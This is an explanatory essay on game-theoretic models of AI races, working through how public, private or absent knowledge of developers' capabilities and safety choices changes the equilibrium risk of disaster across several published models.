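# Revealing safety versus revealing capability in models of AI races

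## What developers in a race model can know about each other

A model of an AI race is a small mathematical game in which two or more developers compete to build a powerful technology first. Precautions slow a developer down, and an accident with the winner's technology harms everyone, including the losers. Researchers use these games to study what makes an accident more likely, such as more competitors, more hostility between them, or a bigger reward for cutting corners. The risk also depends on how much developers know about their rivals' capabilities, precautions and progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowledge of capabilities can raise the chance of disaster. Knowledge of a rival's precautions or progress may not have the same effect, which depends on who learns what and when.

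### The basic race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each developer has a capability, meaning how fast it could build the technology if it took no precautions. Each also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If developer A has capability 0.4 and chooses safety 0.3, it scores 0.1. If developer B has capability 0.3 and chooses safety 0.1, it scores 0.2 and wins, although A is both more capable and more careful.

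The winner then uses its technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When B wins with a safety level of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent. A's precautions make no difference, because A's technology is never used.

A winner whose technology works receives 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A developer that watches its rival succeed receives 1 − e, where e is enmity: how much a developer loses when a rival succeeds. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. (Teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph would need an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave aside.) If s stands for the safety level, A's expected payoff is

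s(A) × chance that A wins + (1 − e) × s(B) × chance that B wins.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use the same payoff but add luck, so a lead in score improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing a win. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness.

In both models, each developer's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a ceiling, μ. Skimping on safety can determine who wins the race when μ is small, but it gains little when μ is large, because differences in capability then mostly determine the winner.

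A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others choose. Suppose neither developer knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the actual position of AI researchers, who know their resources but not how hard the problem is. Set e and μ both to 0.5, and suppose B chooses safety 0.5. If A also chooses 0.5, it wins half the time and its expected payoff is 0.375. Dropping to 0.4 raises its chance of winning to 68 percent but lowers its expected payoff to 0.352, because its wins end in disaster more often. Rising to 0.6 also lowers the payoff, to 0.362. So 0.5 is A's best response to 0.5, and by symmetry it is B's as well. Both choosing 0.5 is therefore an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others.

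The same comparison of gain and loss gives the general rule. If A cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and each race it wins instead of B is worth e × s more to it. But A also runs an extra risk of ε in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when e × s/μ = 1/2, which gives s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. For n developers, s = μ/(en).

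Both developers do worse in this equilibrium than they would if both took full precautions. With these numbers, full precautions would give each an expected payoff of 0.75, exactly twice the equilibrium payoff. But A could then raise its own payoff to about 0.77 by reducing its precautions to 0.9, and B has the same incentive.

Disaster risk is the probability that the race ends in disaster when developers make their equilibrium choices, averaged over the random draw of their capabilities. In the example, it is 50 percent.

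### Endowments and choices

Game theorists use "information" broadly. Dubey and Kaneko (1984), in *Information patterns and Nash equilibria in extensive games*, define it as what players know about moves made by others and by chance. The basic race has both kinds of move, because chance determines the developers' capabilities and the developers choose their safety levels.

A capability assigned by chance is an endowment. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose players are states, treat it as the result of existing attributes such as GDP and military spending, which no state can change during the race. Publishing an endowment changes what rivals believe, and therefore what they do. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein, who later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would not succeed in building one. That knowledge would have changed his actions without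 any change in the German programme.

Models of AI races usually compare three conditions. Under no information, no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own. Under private information, each developer knows only its own capability. Under public information, or capability transparency, each developer knows every developer's capability before choosing a safety level.

A choice is different because the player who makes it may know in advance that others will see it. Visibility then changes the incentive to make the choice, as well as what rivals believe. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows this with a simple two-by-two game. One player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

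| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the row player should play Up, which earns her one point more than Down whatever the column player does. He can work this out, so he plays Left, and each gets 1. If she instead commits to Down and he sees this before he moves, his best reply is Right, and she gets 2. The payoffs are unchanged, and Down still earns her one point less than Up against either column. She does better only because he sees her choice before he makes his own.

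A developer in a race may have to consider how its rival will respond to seeing its precautions. If the rival's best response is to take more precautions of its own, the developer benefits from showing its caution. But if the rival's best response is to rush ahead, the developer is worse off than if it had kept its caution hidden.

A quantity called "capability" is not necessarily an endowment. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms picks a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is its starting level plus the sum of all the speeds it has chosen since. Only the starting level is an endowment. Publishing a firm's capability over time therefore reveals its conduct, and a firm that expects this may choose its speed differently.

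### When a choice comes to light

Disclosure can come late, after everyone has chosen. Take the race with e = μ = 0.5 once more:

Developer A expects developer B to choose a safety level of 0.5, so A chooses 0.5 too. An auditor then publishes B's choice, which is 0.5, as A expected. If A could choose again, it would still choose 0.5.

A learns nothing from the publication, because A had already predicted B's choice correctly. B had no reason to act differently in anticipation of the publication, since A could no longer respond. The same is true in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which players do not randomise) of a game without hidden endowments. Kalai (2006), in *Structural Robustness of Large Games*, calls an equilibrium ex-post Nash if no player would want to change their choice after seeing what the others did. The equilibrium of matching pennies is not ex-post Nash. One player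 wants the two coins to show the same face and the other wants them to differ, so both randomise, and once the coins are on the table, one of them always wants to turn his over.

Suppose each developer knows its own capability but not its rival's, again with e = 0.5. In the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues derive for two developers, each chooses safety equal to its capability divided by 1 + e. A developer with capability 0.45 chooses 0.30, and one with 0.15 chooses 0.10. The stronger developer wins because its capability minus safety is 0.15, against 0.05 for its rival. It predicted the rival's rule correctly but could not have predicted the rival's capability. Once the rival's choice reveals that capability, the winner learns that it could have chosen safety of almost 0.40 and still won. Kalai (2001), in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, shows that such regret can arise in equilibrium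 when players have private characteristics and are few, and that under fairly broad conditions it fades as their number grows. Race models have few players. The regret can change the outcome only if the winner may still revise its choice, in which case the disclosure came before choices were final.

Advance disclosure reaches a rival before it chooses, as in the row-and-column game. Conitzer stresses that the player who moves first must be unable to take the move back, and that the other player must see it before moving. If the row player only announces that she will play Down, she can still gain a point by playing Up, and the column player, knowing this, ignores the announcement. A developer's published promise of caution has the same weakness unless something holds the developer to it.

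*Information Conditions, Communication and General Equilibrium*, a paper in mathematical economics, proves that giving players finer information leaves every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game in place. This does not establish that advance disclosure is irrelevant. Kalai describes related results by Dubey and Kaneko as limited to games of complete and perfect information, which rules out hidden capabilities. Even where the result holds, it shows only that the original equilibria survive. In the row-and-column game, Up and Left remain an equilibrium after the row becomes visible, provided the column player plans to play Left whatever he sees. But he would hurt himself by following that plan if she played Down. Theorists therefore often require a sensible reply to every move a player might observe, a condition called subgame perfection, and only Down and Right meet it.

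It also matters how accurately the second player sees the first player's move. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player sees destroys the advantage of moving first. The row-and-column game shows why. Suppose the column player sees the row player's move correctly 99 times in 100. If he is already sure that she will play Down, he treats any sighting of Up as an error and plays Right regardless. She then does better to play Up and collect 3, so he cannot be sure of Down after all. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this finding depends on ruling out randomised choices. If players may randomise and the noise is small, there is always an equilibrium close to the one with a perfect view. Visible commitment therefore seems to keep much of its value, though the players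 now have to settle on one equilibrium among several.

Continuing disclosure happens repeatedly during the race. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in each round, and each commits before it learns the other's choice for that round. Disclosure is therefore late for the current round but early for the next, so a company can follow a conditional strategy, a rule that bases its own safety on what its rival did before. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm advances until it stops for good, and its rival learns of the stop either at once or after a random wait. The time between an action and when others see it is called the monitoring lag.

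Safety transparency means that rivals see a safety choice in time to respond, so it includes advance and continuing disclosure but not late disclosure. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues has no safety transparency because each team chooses only once, and Fudenberg and Koh remark that questions of observability therefore do not arise. Armstrong and colleagues also describe informally how teams might reach equilibrium by cutting precautions in response to each other's cuts. That would require teams to notice the cuts, but it is not part of the calculation. The model's finding that information is dangerous concerns information about endowments.

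### The sign of the effect

The effect of information is the risk of disaster when developers have the information minus the risk when they don't, with enmity, the number of developers and the range of possible capabilities held fixed. A positive effect means that disclosure makes disaster more likely.

A claim about the effect of making capabilities public also has to state what developers knew beforehand. With two developers and e = μ = 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster risk of 50 percent under no information, about 78 percent under private information and about 67 percent under public information. Making capabilities public raises the risk by 17 percentage points if developers began with no information, but lowers it by 11 if each already knew its own capability. These figures are averages, and the risk for a particular pair of developers may be quite different.

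Disaster risk also takes a different form in models where the race unfolds over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster can occur whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, and it becomes more likely the further capability exceeds that threshold. The threshold rises steadily as safety knowledge improves. The natural measure of risk in this model is the probability that a disaster has occurred by a given date. Comparing that probability with the 50 percent above would mean little, but one can still compare whether disclosure raises or lowers each.

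Researchers disagree about whether developers are safer when they know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues hold that developers are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the effect of making capabilities public depends on how decisive the race is. Another view is that visible safety choices lower the risk, because a developer that sees a rival being cautious may become more cautious itself. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms find it harder to hold back together when they cannot see each other's latest capabilities, and in *Racing to Ruin* that detecting a rival's stop more quickly can help or hurt, depending on how far the firms trust each other to be rational. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants adjusted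 their choices to what their opponents had done before, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. The comparison between revealing safety and revealing capability is itself open to doubt, because a developer may be unable to show how careful it is without also showing how capable it is.

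## The case that revealing capabilities raises the risk

In the abstract of their 2013 report, Armstrong and colleagues claim that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and about their own. They repeat the claim in the abstract of the 2016 journal version and add that the results could point to ways of making AI development safer if they hold in more realistic models. They mention no exception in either abstract, but the report's formulas show that once each developer knows its own capability, making all capabilities public raises the risk in some races and lowers it in others.

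### The three equilibria

All three equilibria depend on μ, the highest capability a developer can have. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret μ as how hard the technology is to build compared with how hard it is to make fully safe.

The no-information equilibrium, s = μ/(en), came from weighing the gain from a tiny cut in safety, ε, against the added risk. The cut lets the developer win more races, and each extra win is worth e × s, but it also adds a risk of ε in the races the developer would have won anyway.

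The cut in safety raises the developer's chance of winning by ε/μ, regardless of how many rivals it has. With more rivals, the developer has more of them to overtake, but overtaking one is less likely to put it ahead of all the others, and these effects cancel out. Extra rivals still lower safety, because a developer that is less likely to win is also less likely to bear the added risk from its own shortcuts.

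Under private information, a developer can choose its level of safety based on its own capability, x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable developer ends up with a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to destroy part of its capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for their own version of the race. The developer therefore wins if all its rivals are less capable, which happens with probability (x/μ)^(n−1).

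Suppose that every developer sets its safety at the same fraction k of its capability. Its score is then (1 − k)x. Scores lie closer together than capabilities do, because stronger developers spend more of their advantage on safety. A cut of ε now carries a developer past every rival whose capability exceeds its own by less than ε/(1 − k). With one rival, this raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)μ), and each extra win is worth e × kx. The cost is ε × x/μ. Setting gain equal to cost gives ek = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). The same steps with n − 1 rivals give

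s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to 1.

When capabilities are public, only the two most capable developers matter, the leader and the runner-up. The gap between their capabilities is Δ. The runner-up can either undercut the leader by choosing a safety level low enough to win, or concede and receive 1 − e if the leader's technology works.

Suppose e = 0.5, the leader has capability 0.45 and the runner-up has 0.25, so Δ = 0.20. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.50, its score is −0.05. The runner-up can beat that with safety just under 0.30, for an expected payoff of almost 0.30. Conceding would give it only 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25, so the runner-up undercuts and the leader loses. If the leader instead chooses 0.40, its score is 0.05, and the runner-up would have to go just below 0.20 to win. Conceding gives the runner-up exactly 0.20, so it gains nothing by undercutting. The highest safety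 level the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore 0.40.

In general, the runner-up must go Δ below the leader's safety level to win, which pays it s − Δ, while conceding pays (1 − e)s. Conceding is at least as good as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = Δ/e,

or full safety if its lead is at least e. A third developer is further behind than the runner-up, so it has even less reason to undercut.

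The runner-up's safety level also helps sustain this equilibrium, although nobody uses its technology. In the example, the runner-up chooses 0.20, which makes its score equal to the leader's. If ties go to the leader, the leader wins but would lose if it added any more precautions.

With that rule for ties, other pairs of choices are also equilibria. Suppose the leader chooses 0.30 and the runner-up 0.10. The leader cannot add safety without losing, and the runner-up gets 0.15 from conceding but would get less than 0.10 from winning. The runner-up's choice therefore limits the leader's safety, even though the runner-up would rather lose the race. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss such cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to set them aside, which is that there is only one pure-strategy equilibrium when luck plays any part in the race. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the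 leader's safety in that equilibrium approaches Δ/e and the runner-up's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e.

### Two races with opposite answers

Disaster risk is 1 minus the winner's average safety level. Consider two developers with e = 1 and μ = 2.

- Under no information, μ/(en) is exactly 1. Both developers take full precautions, and the disaster risk is 0.
- Under private information, each developer's safety level is half its capability. The more capable one wins, and the higher of two random capabilities averages two thirds of μ, or 1.33. Its safety therefore averages 0.67, and the disaster risk is 33.3 percent.
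- Under public information, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all possible leads gives a disaster risk of 41.7 percent.

Here the abstract is right, because each step towards openness makes disaster more likely.

With e and μ both at 0.5, as in the earlier example, the last step, from private to public information, makes disaster less likely. Under private information, the winner's capability averages 0.33, and dividing by 1 + e gives an average safety level of 0.22 and a risk of 77.8 percent. Under public information, the lead averages a third of μ, or 0.17, and dividing by e gives an average safety level of 0.33 and a risk of 66.7 percent.

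The same formulas give the disaster risk for other races between two developers:

| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39.4% | 9.7% |

The last row is the most striking exception. The two developers barely mind losing to each other, yet under private information they still run a risk of almost 40 percent. A weak developer does not know that it is behind, and it keeps its safety low in case its rival is even weaker. Stronger developers know this and lower their safety too. When capabilities are public, a runner-up with so little enmity concedes unless it is very close behind, so the leader can be careful.

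Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the exception in the body of the report. They write that public information can be safer than private information when μ and e are both low. Their formulas allow a more exact statement. Public information is safer than private whenever e is below 1 and μ is no greater than e, for any number of developers. With two developers and enmity up to about 0.62, it remains safer until μ reaches

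((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e),

which is 1.67 when e = 0.5. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with 1 + e cubed instead of squared, which would put the crossing at about 2.4, but the 2013 formulas yield the square.) At e = 1 the exception disappears. Private and public information are equally risky while μ is at most 1, and beyond that public information is always worse.

The report's practical advice is also more qualified than its abstract. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know where μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it private where either is higher. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to agree on a safer course than the equilibrium. Bova and colleagues summarise the finding more cautiously than the abstract does, writing that more knowledge *can* raise the risk.

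Whether publishing capabilities raises or lowers the risk depends on enmity, so a policy that changes enmity can reverse the effect. Bova and colleagues study a Windfall Clause, under which developers promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. A loser then benefits somewhat from the winner's success, which in the model is equivalent to reducing enmity. If e = 1 and the winner must give half its winnings to causes that every developer values as highly as its own profits, effective enmity falls to 0.5. With two developers and μ = 1.6, publishing capabilities raises the risk from 46.7 to 49.5 percent without the clause, but lowers it from 29.3 to 28.0 percent with the clause in force.

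### Close rivals and weak winners

Publishing capabilities has different effects on different pairs of developers. Keep e = 1 and μ = 2, and compare two pairs:

The first pair have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. When capabilities are private, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If both capabilities become public, the stronger one's lead of 0.1 allows it a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

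The second pair have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. When capabilities are private, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.45, which leaves a 55 percent chance of disaster. When both capabilities are public, its lead of 0.8 lets it choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

With two developers, publication makes the race safer if the runner-up has less than 1/(1 + e) of the leader's capability, provided the leader would not have taken full precautions anyway. At e = 1, that threshold is half. The runner-up's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and the leader's, so publication makes this race safer half the time and more dangerous the other half.

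The average risk still rises, from 33.3 to 41.7 percent, because safety cannot exceed 1. A leader that is ahead by 1 already takes full precautions, so a larger lead brings no further benefit. But in close races, risk keeps rising as the lead shrinks, until safety reaches 0. If μ were no more than 1, no lead could exceed 1, and the gains and losses would cancel exactly.

As μ grows, the disaster risk falls under both private and public information, but at different speeds. Armstrong and colleagues explain this by the conditions under which the winner takes risks. Under private information, the winner takes risks only if its capability is below en − e + 1. The winner is the most capable developer, so all n developers must be below that level. The chance of this is ((en − e + 1)/μ)^n, and the average risk when it happens is 1/(n + 1). Disaster risk therefore falls in proportion to 1/μ^n.

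Under public information, a strong winner also takes risks if a rival is close behind. When μ is large, the chance that the top two capabilities lie within a given distance of each other falls only in proportion to 1/μ, and so does the disaster risk. With two developers and e = 1, raising μ from 2 to 4 and then to 8 cuts the risk from 33.3 percent to 8.3 and then 2.1 under private information, and from 41.7 percent to 22.9 and then 12.0 under public information. Secrecy therefore gives the largest proportional reduction in risk where shortcuts matter least, although the overall risk is also lower there.

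Adding developers can widen this gap. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two developers to five raises the risk under public information from 9.7 to 21.9 percent, because a larger field makes a close runner-up more likely. Under private information the risk falls from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because five developers are less likely to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues note that this drop could in principle be a reason to divide one team into several, but dividing would work only in very specific situations, and the new teams would have to forget each other's capabilities. At low μ, extra developers make the race more dangerous under private information as well.

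### Ignorance of one's own capability

In the model, developers are never worse off when none of them knows anyone's capability, including their own. This is the only comparison between information levels that holds without exception. In the race with e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk rises from 0 to 33.3 percent when developers learn their own capabilities, and by another 8.3 points when their rivals' capabilities are published.

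Self-knowledge is dangerous in the model partly because weak developers learn that they are weak. A developer with capability 0.2 knows that it would win only one race in ten, so it loses little by making its own wins more likely to end in disaster, and it chooses a safety level of 0.1. A developer with capability 1.5 knows that it would win three races in four, which by itself should make it more careful than a developer that expects to win half the time. But it also knows that scores are now closer together, because more capable developers choose higher safety levels. A small cut in safety therefore puts it ahead of twice as many possible rivals as it would under no information, and it chooses a safety level of 0.75 instead of 1.

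One objection to the no-information case is that real developers know something about their own capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this case a lower bound on what states know, because states probably have at least some understanding of how to build a new technology. They think the private-information case is closer to real races, which often involve closely guarded secrets.

Armstrong and colleagues anticipated the objection in a footnote. They argue that researchers do not know how hard AI is or which routes are most likely to lead to it.

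This defence is stronger when it appeals to ignorance about which approach will work than when it appeals to ignorance about how hard AI is. The no-information equilibrium requires each developer to believe that it has the same chance of winning as everyone else. Ignorance about difficulty affects every developer alike, so a group with ten times the computing power of its rivals can be quite unsure when anyone will succeed and still have good reason to think that it is ahead. But if success depends on choosing the right approach, and nobody knows which approach is right, even a well-resourced group may have little idea whether it is leading. The defence is therefore plausible for an early field with many competing approaches, but weaker once developers agree on what works and can measure how much of it they have.

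A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, doubted the finding about self-knowledge for a different reason, and distinguished it from the finding about rivals. The commenter argued that a lab's investment in safety can change radically over time, and may rise a great deal if the lab's leaders come to believe that their current or near-term work could cause a catastrophe. Learning about its own progress could then make a lab more careful. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this kind of learning. In their model, every developer knows from the start exactly how much danger each safety level carries, so a developer that learns its own capability learns only how likely it is to win.

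If developers already know their own capabilities, no policy could restore the no-information case. The remaining choice is between private and public information, where the effect of openness depends on enmity, μ and the number of developers. It also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues relax.

### One unseen choice

Because this race has no safety transparency, the runner-up cannot see how cautious the leader is, and it decides whether to undercut based on the safety level it infers from its own capability and the leader's. If the leader chose to be more careful than expected, the runner-up could not notice in time to cut its own safety and overtake, or to become more careful in return.

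The 41.7 percent in the first race is therefore the risk when rivals know each other's capabilities but cannot see each other's precautions and have to predict them.

Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements they did not pursue, including fuzzy knowledge of capabilities, uncertainty about safety levels, and a process that unfolds over time. They thought the simple model could give useful insights without them. Fudenberg and Koh report that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) have since added market structure to the same static game.

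The report informally describes a "persistent ratchet effect", in which teams respond to each other's cuts in precautions with cuts of their own. If teams can see rivals lower their precautions, they can presumably also see rivals raise them. A team could then promise to match any increase, or threaten to match any cut, and either might stop the ratchet. The report does not calculate the effect of such promises or threats.

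## The case that the effect depends on how decisive the race is

In the race studied by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer whose score is ahead by even a thousandth is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the payoffs and the random capabilities but let luck affect who wins. They find that when luck matters enough, public capabilities are safer than private ones, and that the earlier warning applies only to highly decisive races.

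### How luck enters

A developer's score is still its capability minus its safety level. If A's score is ahead of B's by d, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50 percent when the scores are level. At m = 0, each developer wins half the time whatever it does. With a lead of 0.1, A wins 62 percent of races at m = 5 and 88 percent at m = 20. As m goes to infinity, the higher score always wins and the earlier model returns.

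Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, m, to be low when developers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one. When m is low, a developer can know its own capability exactly and still have little idea whether it will win, so low decisiveness is different from having no information.

### Close rivals and distant ones

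As in the earlier model, publishing capabilities leads distant rivals to compete less and close rivals to cut safety. Luck weakens the effect most for close rivals, for example in a race between two equally capable developers.

Suppose both know that they are equal, and both choose safety s. If A cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by m × ε/4, and each extra win is worth e × s more to it than a loss. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of races that A would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when m × e × s/4 = 1/2, which gives

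s = 2/(m × e),

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.9, both developers take full precautions until m reaches about 2.2. Their safety is 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.11 at m = 20, and it goes to 0 as luck disappears. Decisiveness and enmity enter only as a product, so halving either one doubles the safety level, as long as that level stays below 1.

If the developers differ in capability, A's best response below full safety satisfies

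s(A) = (1 − e) × s(B) + 1/(m × chance that B wins),

and B's condition mirrors it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that these equations have no closed solution at finite m, but a computer can solve them for any given pair. With e = 0.9, they give these risks for an equal pair and for a pair whose capabilities are 0.45 apart:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score lead of 0.1 | Disaster risk, equal pair | Disaster risk, unequal pair |
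|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% | 44% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% | 57% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 59% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Lowering m from infinity to 5 almost halves the equal pair's risk but reduces the unequal pair's by only 6 points. The unequal pair's risk is highest when there is a little luck. Without luck, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.50 and win with almost no margin. At m = 20 it needs a margin, so it lowers its safety to 0.45, and it still loses about one race in nine to a rival whose safety is only 0.10.

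A small amount of luck matters less when capabilities are private than when they are public. A developer that doesn't know its rival's capability could never be sure that a small cut in safety would win the race, so extra uncertainty about the result makes less difference to it. Scores also tend to be further apart. In a race without luck where e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the winner's score under private information is ahead by 0.23 on average, so a little luck would seldom change the result. Under public information, the leader uses its whole advantage to be safer and wins by a tiny margin.

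### The switch at m = 6

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate the race with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. Private information is riskier than public information below about m = 6 and less risky above it. At that point, the disaster risk is a little above 40 percent in both conditions.

A decisiveness of 6 is already quite high. If two developers are equally capable but one takes full precautions and the other only half, the less careful one wins 95 percent of the time at m = 6. So in this example, publishing capabilities lowers the risk even in some races where cutting corners greatly improves a developer's chance of winning.

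The no-information case remains at least as safe as the private-information case, however decisive the race is. In the simulated race, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for the no-information case gives zero risk until m reaches about 4.8, and only about 5 percent at m = 6.

When m is above 6 in the simulation, the disaster risk is higher under public information than under private information, but this gap closes as the race approaches the one without luck. Without luck, the earlier formulas give the winner an average safety level of 0.505 in both cases, and so a disaster risk of 49.5 percent.

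The two risks differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In the draft of August 2023, where the axis is easier to read, Emery-Xu and colleagues plot decisiveness (m) only up to 20. Solving the equations for public information at m = 20 gives a risk of about 55 percent. The risk under private information must be below 49.5 percent there, because it rises with m towards that limit. The gap is therefore at least 5 points at the edge of the plot, and it disappears at higher values of m. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the risk under public information falls mildly above m = 20, but they don't mention that the two risks converge.

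In this race, public information is riskier than private information only when there is some luck but not too much. If μ is 1.4 instead of 1.44, publishing capabilities lowers the risk at low decisiveness, raises it at m = 20, and lowers it again, from 50.9 to 50.5 percent, when there is no luck.

At e = 0.9, public and private information are equally risky in the limit when μ is 1.44 to two decimal places, which is the value used in the simulation. The condition that Emery-Xu and colleagues print for public information to be riskier in the limit gives a higher threshold. It has a cube where it should have a square, in both the draft and the journal version. With the cube, the threshold is μ = 2.84, and with the square it is 1.64, so by either version public information should be clearly safer in the limit at μ = 1.44. Even the squared version doesn't apply when enmity is this high, because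 it assumes that the strongest developers take full precautions under private information, and no one does at the μ where the risks are equal. The misprint doesn't affect the simulation.

The abstract's statement that public information is less risky "except under high decisiveness" therefore needs qualifying, because high decisiveness alone doesn't make publication dangerous. In the earlier race with e = 0.1 and μ = 1, public information was much safer even without luck. Publication does harm when decisiveness, enmity and μ are all high enough.

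### The cliff in the original race

The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), much of it joint work with Nuño Sempere, had already traced the problem to a discontinuity in the chance of winning. If the higher score always wins, either of two developers with equal scores can turn an even chance into a certain win by giving up a tiny amount of safety. The cut is worthwhile at any safety level above zero, because the gain is finite while the added risk is infinitesimal.

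The post replaces the cliff with a smooth chance of winning and derives a general rule. A developer should move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of avoiding disaster) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if its rival wins.

When both developers are equally safe, the right-hand side equals e. Suppose e = 0.9 and both have a safety level of 0.50. A then cuts its safety by 10 percent, to 0.45. At m = 2, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52.5 percent, a relative rise of 5 percent. The ratio is 2, which is above 0.9, so the cut leaves A worse off. At m = 20, the same cut raises A's chance of winning to 73 percent. The ratio drops to about 0.2, so the cut leaves A better off.

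According to the post, uncertainty about a rival's capability also has an effect somewhat like luck. This helps explain why publication is so dangerous for close rivals in the original race, since it removes the uncertainty that had smoothed the discontinuity. A commenter concluded that anything that removes the discontinuity will probably improve safety. The commenter thought such discontinuities mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody is sure who will win and a developer can capture much of the value without being first. On this view, a little more information about rivals is probably harmless.

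The commenter's conclusion is too broad if it means that smoothing is enough. Private information removes the cliff, but that same race with e = 0.1 and μ = 1 is still very dangerous. The two reasons for doubting the cliff also correspond to different quantities in the model, since uncertainty about who will win means low decisiveness and value left over for the loser means low enmity. Another commenter attributed the bad incentives to the money and power that a developer gains each time its AI becomes slightly stronger. Those incentives would remain even if no race had a cliff at the end.

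Top AI labs regularly published their results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety. In their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say this contradicts the original model's prediction. One possible explanation is that luck helps decide who wins the race. But low enmity or large differences in capability could also explain the labs' behavior, so we can't conclude from it that decisiveness is low. They also caution readers against relying heavily on any one model, including theirs.

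### Missiles, satellites and secret bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical races, one for each combination of public or private capabilities and a wide or narrow gap.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap of the 1950s as their case of private capabilities and a wide gap, and argue that the United States adopted a risky strategy because it believed it was behind. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had built over 1,000.

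In the model, however, a developer under private information knows its own capability and has accurate beliefs about the range of capabilities its rival might have. The United States was wrong about its rival, partly because Khrushchev was bluffing, and the model doesn't allow for bluffing. Building more missiles is also different from taking fewer precautions with each one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed their account of Soviet behavior between versions. In the August 2023 draft, Soviet leaders knew that they were ahead in capability and therefore developed missiles more slowly. In the journal version, they exaggerated their arsenal in the hope that the Americans would give up. If the case fits the model under either account, it can't do much to test the model.

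The space race is an example of a race with public capabilities and a narrow gap. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower prioritized a delayed satellite project, and the first American satellite followed in January 1958. Sputnik made the United States hurry, but Emery-Xu and colleagues give little evidence that it also made the Americans less careful, and they concede that the space race probably involved less risk than many other technology races.

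Their example of private capabilities and a narrow gap is South Africa, which pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. No rival joined in, which they attribute to the secrecy. But they name no rival that was close behind and would have raced had it known, so there may have been no race for secrecy to prevent.

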